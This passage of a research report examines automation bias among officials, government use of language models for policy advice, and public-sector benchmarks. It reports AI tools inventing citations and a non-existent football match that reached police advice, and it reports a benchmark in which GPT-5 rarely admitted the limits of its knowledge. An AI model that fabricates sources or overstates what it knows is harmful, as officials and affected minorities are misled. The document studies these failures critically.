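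In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, the preferences that participants stated beforehand influenced their choices just as much without a system as with either one, so neither system seems to have strengthened or weakened those preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues go further than their figures support when they conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. Officials may do something similar when they know which answer the minister would like.

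People followed biased advice much more often in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, not an average, but it is still far above the 55% in the European study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A ministry that has not tested its own staff would therefore be unwise to assume either figure.

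### Stereotypes and civil servants

Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it fits their own stereotypes or preferences, a tendency called selective adherence. This would be a serious problem in the marriage brief. An official who already thinks of unregistered marriage as a Muslim issue might check a surprising claim about Hindu couples but accept a familiar one about Muslims without checking it.

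*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human experts had. In the second and third experiments, the low-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others.

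The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The last two columns include only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from experts | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

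Citizens trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted the experts, and civil servants trusted it less. This is evidence against automation bias in the sense of deferring more to machines than to people. It does not show that people are careful with advice in general, because the researchers told everyone that the score was 95% accurate, so a careful person might have had good reason to follow it.

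In the second experiment, citizens were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The difference was 3.7 percentage points, but the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test). The difference was no larger when the score came from an algorithm. People seem to have already held the stereotype and been more willing to follow advice that fit it, whatever its source.

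The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible and fits the finding that civil servants unaware that public bodies used algorithms were not clearly more sceptical of the algorithm's score than of the experts'.

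Nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, though, so they may always have differed from the citizens. The civil servants may also have guessed what the survey was about. Even if the scandal caused the difference, it made people alert to one well-known injustice involving ethnic background. Officials who had learned to be careful when they saw a Moroccan name would probably not also notice that a brief on marriage never mentioned Roma couples.

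### Caseworkers and officials who use language models

All of these professionals saw scores or recommendations. Text from a language model looks more persuasive because it gives reasons in confident prose. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food assistance. Some worked alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

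Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 76% with a chatbot that was almost always right. The next table compares results on the same 35 questions when caseworkers saw no suggestion, a correct one or a wrong one.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

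The first row is the worrying one, although it rests on only four questions. Most caseworkers knew the answers to the easy questions, but many abandoned them when the chatbot disagreed. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following it about 70% of the time, almost regardless of how good it was. Years of experience made little difference to how well they did.

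The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. More suspicion would not have solved their problem, because they would have rejected good advice along with the bad, and they needed a way to tell the two apart. Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to look anything up, which an official could do. But 37% of them failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, and that seems quite realistic for busy people.

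Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied only eight people, but all were government officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. The officials handled some historical claims with a language model and some without. The model read the claim, suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the worker and the employer, which the official could edit. Experienced colleagues then compared the resulting questionnaires without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

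All eight officials found the tool useful, and all eight said it was important to edit its drafts. Yet their colleagues saw no average improvement in quality, and the officials saved an average of four seconds. A staff survey alone would have overstated the tool's benefit. The model did clearly help two officials. They said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires they wrote with it. Without the model, their questionnaires had been weaker than their colleagues'. Two people are not much evidence, but the result suggests a model may help most where an official's own work is weakest.

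The results were better at the Central Bank of Ireland, where *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that staff who used generative AI produced work of 17% higher quality than a control group and finished it 34% faster. Neither this experiment nor the one in Colorado tested what happens when the model is biased. A general quality score might not reveal bias anyway, because a brief can become clearer and better organised while still leaving out the same people.

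Policymakers have considerable faith in expert review. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, offered 813 Italian policymakers a choice between summaries of research that differed in cost, delivery time and method. At the same cost and speed, they preferred summaries by AI with expert review to those by experts alone, and strongly disliked those by AI alone. They also accepted AI more readily when they read that someone had validated the model for this kind of work. These preferences are sensible, but the study measured only what policymakers would trust and did not test whether reviewers would catch bias. An "expert-reviewed" label could make a biased summary more influential if the experts had behaved like the caseworkers in Los Angeles.

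### From a shortlist to a policy brief

The hiring and lending experiments apply most directly to the recommendation at the end of a brief, which is likely to have a real but limited effect. If an agent recommends compulsory civil marriage, many officials will disagree, as the recruiters and bankers often did, but a year of such briefs may still move the ministry's decisions in one direction.

Reviewers will probably catch fewer omissions than these experiments suggest they catch bad recommendations, because the participants could always see the options they were choosing between. The Italian and German professionals could reject the man the system recommended because the woman was on the same screen. The Dutch participants could overrule the score because a written evaluation contradicted it. When a brief leaves out an option, reviewers can't choose it from the brief, and they have no contrary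 evidence to prompt them to look for it.

Framing lies somewhere in between. Fisher and colleagues' budget task shows that a change of emphasis can move money between areas even when people can see all four. But the task involved city departments and a partisan chatbot, not a family policy with a cultural tilt, so the size of the shift cannot be assumed to apply there.

Biased advice is even harder to catch when there is no right answer. Caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, even though an expert could have marked every answer right or wrong. A reviewer of the marriage brief has no correct answer to compare it with, but she can still check specific things, such as whether it reports the religious council's argument accurately.

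In other respects, the experiments probably understate people's ability to catch biased advice. The caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question, and the members of the public had no career at stake and no colleague to ask. An official has days to check files and call people. Several people also normally review a brief on a sensitive law, though this adds little if they all share the same gaps in knowledge. Ordinary review by a competent official seems likely to remove many false statements and some one-sided recommendations, but to miss most omissions.

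### Attempts to improve review

A common suggestion is that officials decide what they think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and two co-authors tested interfaces that slowed people down, including one that made them answer first. Together, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Deciding first is not a complete defence, since Fisher and colleagues' participants all wrote down their own budget before the chatbot commented on it and still changed it. The first budget did provide a record of what changed and in which direction, and listing the affected groups before an agent starts serves the same purpose.

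The evidence on training is encouraging but scattered. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Orchinik and Rand in which a light lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. But the academy also selects its cadets, so the difference cannot all be credited to training. None of this work concerned cultural bias, and a lesson on how models go wrong will not teach people the facts they need to catch a particular error, such as what a Hindu widow can inherit.

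Prompting people to think about their own prejudices may also help. In the University of Washington experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand could increase by 13% the chance that people chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Like the reaction of the Dutch civil servants, this suggests that people can correct for a bias when they have just been reminded of it. It is unclear how long such a reminder lasts, and a ministry can't rely on scandals to renew it.

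Gosciak and colleagues considered adding warnings, confidence scores or quotations from the rules to a chatbot's suggestions. They are wary of warnings, which can also reduce trust in correct advice. Quotations are more promising because a reviewer can check them, and the team is now testing whether they make caseworkers more accurate. For the marriage brief, quotations would help an official confirm that the agent has described a cited judgment accurately, but they would not reveal sources that the agent never found.

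A second reviewer probably helps most when they have information the first lacks. In all three Dutch experiments, more than three quarters of participants sided with the personnel officer's written evaluation against the score. Every participant saw such an evaluation, so the experiments can't show how much it helped, but they show that people will use independent evidence when it is presented alongside the advice. Attaching a page from a women's refuge to the marriage brief would probably help more than adding a second signature from an official who had read only the brief.

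The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work for policymakers, recommends giving reviewers clearer guidelines on when to override a system and data on their own performance and possible biases. Participants had asked for both. A personnel department can easily compile such data by counting how many women each recruiter has chosen. A policy team would first have to decide what counts as an omission, for example by having members of the affected communities mark omissions in a sample of old briefs.

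These proposals would be fairly cheap to test on briefs. Researchers could give officials the same four-page brief on religious marriages, with the option of retrospective recognition removed from some copies, and ask what the minister still needed to know. Half of the officials would review the brief as usual, and half would first list the groups and options they expected to see. The complete copies would show how often officials reported gaps that did not exist. If 20% of officials noticed the missing option under ordinary review, about 80 incomplete copies in each half would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 40%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited more people than this (1,345 civil servants), as did Burlacu (813 policymakers).

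## What records of real government use show

Governments have used language models for several years, and some evidence of that use is public, including registers of AI tools, replies to information requests, interviews with officials and reports that governments later had to correct. These records show fairly well which tools officials have, but they reveal little about what officials ask them. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which officials review a culturally biased policy brief.

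### Redbox, GovGPT and their replacements

The best-documented tool is Redbox, a chatbot that the British government's Incubator for AI built so that civil servants could use commercial models with sensitive documents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described it in a public register in April 2025. According to that entry, *Redbox*, 2,000 people in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office were using the tool that February. They could choose between versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and in one month they uploaded 7,000 documents, including policies and grant evaluations. Redbox did not search the internet, so it could not have researched the brief on religious marriages as an agent would.

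By summer 2025, Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. Marsh reports that the government was winding it down by October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free for many departments. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the government's earlier trial of a paid version of Copilot with 20,000 employees in late 2024. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the minister Ian Murray later told a parliamentary committee that newer, widely available platforms had superseded several of the government's pilots.

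Murray kept Consult, a tool that groups and summarises responses to public consultations. The government says it works a thousand times faster than human analysts, a figure the Institute for Government quotes, but this is not evidence that a small group's objections still appear once the responses are grouped. Consult probably matters more for minorities than Redbox did, because a consultation is often their only formal chance to influence a policy, and models have represented rare opinions poorly in tests.

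The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) adopted Redbox because its staff could not share classified information with public chatbots, according to a second register entry, DBT's *Redbox*. The department has since developed its copy into a separate product. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, describe a "Submissions Checker" that reviews advice before it goes to ministers. A policy adviser praised it as "an independent pair of eyes" that challenges the argument and the evidence. The tool would be less independent if an official had drafted the submission with a language model, since both models might omit the same things. Dennen and Chernbumroong give no figures for the errors it catches or misses.

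Switzerland's GovGPT is less well documented. Swiss newspapers have mentioned it repeatedly, but Marsh notes that official government websites have not. Its developers built it on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. According to Swissinfo, a committee of the lower house of parliament voted 15 to 9 for a separate assistant for politicians, hosted in Switzerland to keep its answers independent of foreign influence.

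Germany has similar aims for KIPITZ, its federal AI platform. But the federal administration mostly uses non-European models, including Llama, Google's Gemma and models from China's DeepSeek, according to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*. Running a foreign model on a domestic server keeps documents in the country and lets the government replace the model, but it doesn't remove any cultural bias the model acquired in training.

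### What registers record

The Redbox entry is long and fairly candid, but it shows how little a register can reveal about cultural bias. Under model performance, DSIT wrote that the tool's purpose was to provide access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". Under completeness and representativeness, it wrote that users take responsibility for their own data. Users also had to check the outputs themselves, and a footer reminded them that models make mistakes.

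Users could rate each answer from one to five stars, and the developers reviewed the ratings every month. Such ratings will reveal answers that annoy people, but an official who had not thought of Roma couples might give five stars to a well-written brief that left them out. The system stored data for 30 days, in a form that even administrators could not read. This protected confidential work, but anyone who investigated a brief two months later would have had to rely on whatever the official had saved.

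A detailed entry can also be wrong or go out of date. DSIT stated that no external supplier was involved in Redbox, whereas Marsh writes that the consultancy Accenture partly developed it. They may be describing different versions, but someone who had only the register would not know that the accounts differ.

Registers are incomplete as well. Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The German government listed more than 200 AI applications in July 2024. When members of parliament asked again in 2025, it declined to give a total, saying that AI was now part of word processors, firewalls and other standard software. It gave no information about the intelligence services' use of AI.

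The German government has a point, since counting every program that contains some AI would tell the public very little. Any list of tools also leaves out how officials use them. Copilot can suggest a synonym in one document and the options for a marriage law in another, and both uses would appear under the same entry. To find out whether a model influenced a policy, people need records of how officials used it on that policy.

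### Asking what ministers typed

Journalists and campaigners have tried to obtain such records through freedom of information laws. In 2025, after a request from the magazine *New Scientist*, the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. Most were simple. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant and why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI. The last question assumes that they were slow, so an answer would probably have explained the delay without first checking whether there was one. Seven questions are too few to show how ministers usually use chatbots, but this example shows why it is useful to see the exact wording. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious".

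AlgorithmWatch requested the chatbot prompts of three members of the German government, including the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. In December 2025, Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He said he would dictate ideas, ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, think about the result, and repeat the process four or five times. His ministry replied to AlgorithmWatch in February 2026 that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

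Both statements could be true if Wildberger used the chatbots privately, which is how the members of parliament who later questioned the government understood him. Marsh objects that a minister's thoughts about digital policy are hardly separate from his job. This is convincing, at least for policy. If the justice minister asked a chatbot at home about options for religious marriages and proposed one of them at work the next morning, the chatbot would have contributed to the policy, but the ministry would have no record of it.

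In June 2026, *Die Zeit* reported that at least one of Wildberger's speeches was entirely AI-generated and that others, including four to parliament, probably contained AI-generated passages. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* removed an article by him from its website because its rules exclude AI-generated text. The ministry had not told editors about the use of AI.

Opposition members then asked which speeches AI had helped to write, which prompts the minister had used and what the ministry had put on file. In its reply, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government described prompts and the extent of AI use as intermediate results of internal work and said it had no further information. It also did not know how much working time the ministry's leaders spent with chatbots. It referred to a statement on the ministry's website and maintained that people remained responsible for the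 content. The newspapers had corrected their own pages, but the government kept its position that text checked by a person normally needs no label.

In a speech, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz described trying an AI tool on a planned law to encourage people to work past retirement age. He called its suggestions astonishing, down to the specific wording, but did not name the tool. Without the prompt and the answer, nobody can compare the suggestions with the law that followed.

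### Use that officials do not report

Ordinary officials' use of chatbots is harder to trace than that of ministers, who face questions from journalists. Tangi and colleagues (2025), whose work on European administrations Marsh cites, call undocumented use "shadow use" and consider it already widespread. The wide gap that Esnaashari and colleagues found between officials' own use and formal adoption also suggests this, but it does not measure secrecy, because an official may use a chatbot openly before their employer adopts one.

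Interviews give some idea of why public servants use AI tools at work. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian government bodies, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. People had learned to use free tools on their own devices and then wanted the same help at work, where employers had sometimes banned the tools or not authorised them. In policy work, uses included generating ideas, summarising documents and analysing problems. The researchers recruited people who knew about AI, partly through referrals, so the interviews cannot show how common any of this was.

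The interviewees worried about biased output and losing control of data on First Nations, Australia's Indigenous peoples. Many First Nations organisations want their communities to decide who uses such data and for what. An official who pasted a community's health records into a public chatbot to summarise them could take that decision away from the community, even if the summary was accurate.

Most interviewees also preferred to use generative AI for internal work and keep it away from services that deal directly with the public. Their caution was reasonable, given that Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use a language model, had unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. But policy advice is internal work too. A rule that keeps chatbots away from the public will protect claimants from wrong answers, but it still lets officials use a chatbot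 when they work on the law that decides who can claim.

### A president and his opponents ask Gemini

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted a reply from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini", and the result was close to an accidental swap test. Lee had invited the heads of two new agencies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecutions, to cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that agencies which might have to investigate the government should keep their distance from it. According to Gemini's reply, excluding the agency heads would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president.

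*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians also asked Gemini. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and was warned that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary hearing that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won published a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* asked whether the practice was right and was told that, in principle, such officials were not among those who attend, according to *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report.

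The answers conflict less than the politicians implied. The agency heads' attendance at cabinet meetings may be legal but still break a long-standing custom. No prosecutor general had attended one in the previous 25 years, and critics saw this restraint as a social consensus that earlier governments had respected. Answers draw on the statute or the custom depending on whether the question is about presidential powers or public confidence. The justice ministry would have the same problem if it asked whether the state may regulate religious marriages and took the answer as advice on whether it should.

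Lee's office said that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked a chatbot how to govern. However, the reply he posted also judged the opposing argument, calling it sophistry. He had been asking agency heads to attend since at least January, so he was using Gemini to defend a policy he had already chosen.

We can't tell from this episode how much the wording alone mattered, because the same question can produce different answers and nobody repeated each question under controlled conditions. Disclosure did help, though, because within two days the public had seen several answers that made Lee's look incomplete. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the account of AI and bureaucracy discussed earlier, makes a similar case for disclosure in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). She wants leaders to say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it, and warns that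 the source a chatbot names may not be where its answer came from. She also suggests consulting several models, preferably from different countries. That would have been better than asking Gemini five times, although models from different countries often give similar advice.

### References to studies that do not exist

The clearest documented failures in AI-assisted policy papers are invented references. References have a predictable form, so a model can combine a real author, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a study that doesn't exist. Several known examples concern schools, health or welfare.

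| Document | Who found the errors | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's draft policy on phones in schools, 2024 | The *Alaska Beacon*, a news site | The education commissioner said she had used AI for a first draft; some errors remained in the corrected version |
| US government report on children's health, May 2025 | NOTUS, a news site | The White House blamed formatting and replaced references |
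| Health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, by Deloitte, May 2025 | *The Independent*, a local news site | Deloitte said it had used AI for a few citations and agreed to correct them |
| Review of Australian welfare penalties by Deloitte, July 2025 | Christopher Rudge, a legal academic | Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o, reissued the report and repaid part of its fee |
| Ten-year schools plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, August 2025 | Journalists at the broadcaster CBC | The education department promised to correct the online version |

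The evidence that AI caused the errors varies. The Alaskan commissioner and Deloitte admitted using it. Journalists found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses in the American report. Nobody has proved that AI invented the references in the Canadian schools plan. One of them cites a film that does not exist, and the same reference appears in a university's style guide as a made-up example.

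Outsiders found the errors in all five documents, mostly by looking up references or asking the supposed authors. They could do this because the documents were public and anyone can check whether a study exists. Readers can't use the same method to find a policy option that the advice left out. The number of known cases therefore reflects how easily people can detect invented references, and doesn't show that they are the main problem with AI-assisted advice.

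Those responsible for the Australian, American and Canadian health documents insisted that the corrections did not affect the substance. This may be true if other evidence supports the same recommendations. But the references may never have influenced the recommendations, in which case readers had less reason to trust the recommendations than the long bibliography suggested. A better correction would state which claim depended on each invented source and what supports that claim now.

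### Whether transparency leads to correction

Each of these corrections began when someone could read a document, a speech or a chatbot's reply and compare it with something else, and none began with an entry in a register. For advice on marriage law, publishing the brief and its sources would probably help more than registering the tool that drafted it. New Zealand's government aims to publish most cabinet papers within 30 working days of a final decision. Under such a policy, a Roma organisation could discover that the brief had omitted Roma couples, but only after the cabinet had decided.

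Disclosure may also reduce trust in a government. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less. The experiments concerned people such as teachers, job applicants and designers, not ministries. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI, which suggests that disclosure is the better choice for anyone who expects their use of AI to be discovered.

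Most officials have little reason to expect that their use of AI will be exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry loses 10 points of public trust if it discloses AI use and 20 if it is exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%, and for an internal brief the chance is far lower. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, describes the same incentive among presidents. Lee published a chatbot's answer and faced days of criticism, while President Trump told reporters that he used AI and declined to say how. Ministries are therefore unlikely to disclose much voluntarily, and those that do may look worse than those that keep quiet.

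A loss of trust is not always bad, because readers should trust a brief less if it relied heavily on an untested model. But labelling text as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-generated messages on public policies. The messages changed people's support by about 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no clear difference to this effect. A general label can therefore damage a ministry's reputation without protecting readers from a one-sided argument. This is a reason to prefer disclosure that readers can act on, such as the prompts, the sources and the options that officials rejected.

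### Has a model's cultural bias changed a policy?

No published case shows that cultural bias in a language model's advice changed a government's policy. The closest cases each lack something.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the main precedent for serious harm to people of foreign background, but it involved no language model. Between 2005 and 2019, tax officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, often over minor mistakes, and demanded that many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a statistical system helped to select applications for checking, and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed each selected application, but Amnesty International found that the system did not show the official why it had given a high risk score. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using nationality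 this way was discriminatory. Harsh legislation and the courts' long acceptance of it also contributed, so removing the indicator would not have prevented the scandal. The scandal took years to emerge even though every family had received a letter demanding money, whereas people affected by a policy brief that leaves out an option receive no notice of the omission.

In Britain, a language model contributed false information to police advice about a group of football supporters. In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police had cited trouble at a match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that his force did not use AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot. He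 retired within days. Official inspectors criticised the force for looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The invented match was one of several errors, so it may not have changed the decision. The advice concerned a single event, and nobody has shown that the error came from a cultural bias in the model.

Benli-Trichet, Kübler and Stojanović (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, studied translation tools in the Swiss federal administration through documents and two group discussions with officials. The tools helped French and Italian speakers work in their own languages. But they performed best in German, because less training text exists for the other national languages, and worst in Romansh, the smallest of them. The researchers warn that staff may come to treat the better-supported languages as the reference versions, and that regional and cultural expressions disappear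 in translation. If this happened in a consultation on Romansh schools, officials could miss distinctions that mattered to respondents. The study is exploratory and does not trace any policy to a translation.

Some observers believe chatbots have already shaped a major policy, though one with no particular cultural content. When President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, people worked out that each country's rate was its trade surplus with the United States divided by its exports there, then halved. Several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked for an easy way to balance trade. Marsh calls the connection unprovable, and he is right, because the formula is simple enough that an official could have thought of it without help. Proving the connection would require the prompt, the answer and some evidence of what the officials would otherwise have done.

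Governments rarely keep or release records of how they use language models for policy advice, so the absence of a documented case is weak evidence that the advice has been free of harmful bias. Suppose bias had changed 100 policies and each case had a 1% chance of coming to light. The chance that all 100 would have stayed hidden is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

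## Testing a model for the administration that will use it

Researchers usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A justice ministry that wanted an agent to prepare its brief on religious marriages would not find a benchmark based on similar work. In a review published in January 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for use in the public sector.

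### What a public-sector benchmark needs

Rystrøm and colleagues derived their criteria from research on public administration and automation. A benchmark should divide the work into tasks that each produce something useful, with later tasks depending on earlier ones. For the marriage brief, the tasks would be the search, the list of affected groups, the options and the draft. If a benchmark scored only the draft, an agent could score well by writing fluently about whatever its search had found.

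The tasks should also be realistic, using real documents and appearing in roughly the same proportions as in officials' work. They should come from the public sector or fall under the same strict requirements for fair procedure and documentation. The benchmark should also report the agent's cost and its fairness to different groups. Only eight benchmarks had both linked tasks and a public-sector subject, and they covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security.

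Fairness was the rarest feature, reported in only 1.9% of the papers, while 20.7% reported cost. Most papers that reported fairness studied little else. One reason fairness is rarely reported is that it is hard to define. Suppose an agent finds 90% of the relevant judgments on Muslim couples and 70% of those on Roma couples. It fails a test that requires equal performance but passes one that requires at least 65% for every group. The reviewers agreed less about whether a paper measured fairness than about any other criterion. They suspect that designers tend to follow technical convention and use whatever data are available, and little test material exists for small minorities.

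The reviewers used a language model to label the papers and checked its labels against experts' labels on a sample of 54. The model labelled 27% of the sample as having linked tasks, while the experts labelled only 9% that way. Even with this generous labelling, the review found no complete benchmark, so its main finding is fairly reliable. However, the model identified fewer public-sector papers than the experts did (15% compared with 24%), so the review may have missed a few relevant ones.

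Some agent tests cover several languages. MAPS reports agents' performance in 11. X-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on websites, was the only benchmark in the review to report both cost and fairness. These tests can show that an agent performs worse in one language than in another, but not whether its advice suits the people who speak that language.

### A German benchmark

The Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned German company that prints passports and banknotes, has built a benchmark for administrative work in German. *MÖVE* (2026), by Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, reports how 39 models summarised documents, answered questions about a text and extracted its topics. The team used ten German datasets, six of which it compiled itself. It also assessed the models' unsupported claims, energy use, and political knowledge and values, as well as the developers' documentation.

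No model came first on every task. Mistral Large 3 wrote the best summaries, and its lead was too large to be due to chance. An older Mistral model led on answering questions, but 15 others were statistically tied with it, so an official who chose it because it ranked first could be relying on luck.

The summary score is the average of four measures. Two compare the meaning of the summary with that of a reference summary written by a person, and one is the share of summaries in German. For the fourth, a language model splits both texts into separate claims and calculates

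F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the summary includes. Suppose a reference summary of a consultation on marriage makes ten claims, two of them about Roma couples. A model that correctly reports only the other eight has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. With the other three measures unchanged, leaving out the Roma couples would lower the overall score by only 0.03, on a task where models scored between 0.46 and 0.78. If the reference had also omitted these couples, a model that mentioned them would score lower.

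The part of MÖVE closest to culture tests models on German politics. They had to predict how 64 parties had answered propositions in the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches voters with parties. The two best models were correct about 67% of the time. Knowing the parties' positions can help a minister who needs support for a bill, but it reveals little about the people the bill affects.

Dalerci and colleagues also had each model argue about eight values from the German constitution, including freedom and equality, as if on a political talk show. They repeated every prompt ten times and gave 2 points for an answer in favour of the value, 1 for a balanced answer and 0 for an answer against it. Six answers in favour, three balanced and one against would earn 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. On average, no model argued against the values, but the scores depended heavily on the judge. GPT-OSS 120B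 scored 0.98 when a language model judged the answers and 0.62 when a smaller program trained on party statements did.

A high score does not necessarily mean good advice, since a balanced discussion of freedom scores lower than unqualified praise. Dalerci and colleagues leave open whether the results show real agreement with the constitution or just a habit of sounding positive. A model that praises both religious freedom and equality between spouses does not help the justice minister choose between them.

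### A Dutch benchmark built from public values

Amsterdam's city government began by asking its staff what a benchmark should measure. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes a board of nine city experts, including a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten values. They rated inclusion highest, followed by factuality, and rated knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data lowest. In a survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot put quality and factuality far ahead of inclusion.

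The researchers then tested 31 models on six dimensions: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. They added honesty after board members said they could accept a model that failed to answer as long as it admitted its limits. To test it, the researchers compiled 530 Dutch prompts that a model could not or should not answer directly, such as questions with a false premise. Language models generated the prompts from examples, and the researchers checked, filtered and corrected them by hand.

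The score for bias by origin comes from simulated hiring decisions that models made in Dutch. It is the largest gap between any two countries in the share of applicants a model would hire. If a model would hire 60% of applicants from one country and 51% from another, the gap is 0.09. The table shows a selection of models, with factuality and honesty rated from 1 to 5.

| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Hiring gap by origin |
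|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Apertus 70B | 2 | 3 | 0.00 |
| GEITje 7B Ultra | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 had the best factuality score but acknowledged its limits in only 14% of the honesty prompts, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. That combination is bad for the marriage brief, because a ministry needs to know when a model has little information about a community. Bias had no clear relationship with cost, so a ministry cannot avoid it by paying more. The zero gaps are weak evidence of fairness, because a model that recommends every applicant, or decides almost at random, will also show no gap.

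Samson and colleagues interpret inclusion as giving consistent answers whatever a person's gender, religion or origin. This suits a chatbot that answers residents' questions, but policy advice sometimes has to treat groups differently. An option that works for couples whose mosque or temple registers their weddings may not work for Roma couples who marry in a family ceremony. The four bias scores also leave out religion and ethnicity, although both are among Amsterdam's 16 protected grounds. The values came from city employees, and a board of Roma, Hindu and Muslim residents might not have ranked cultural knowledge lowest.

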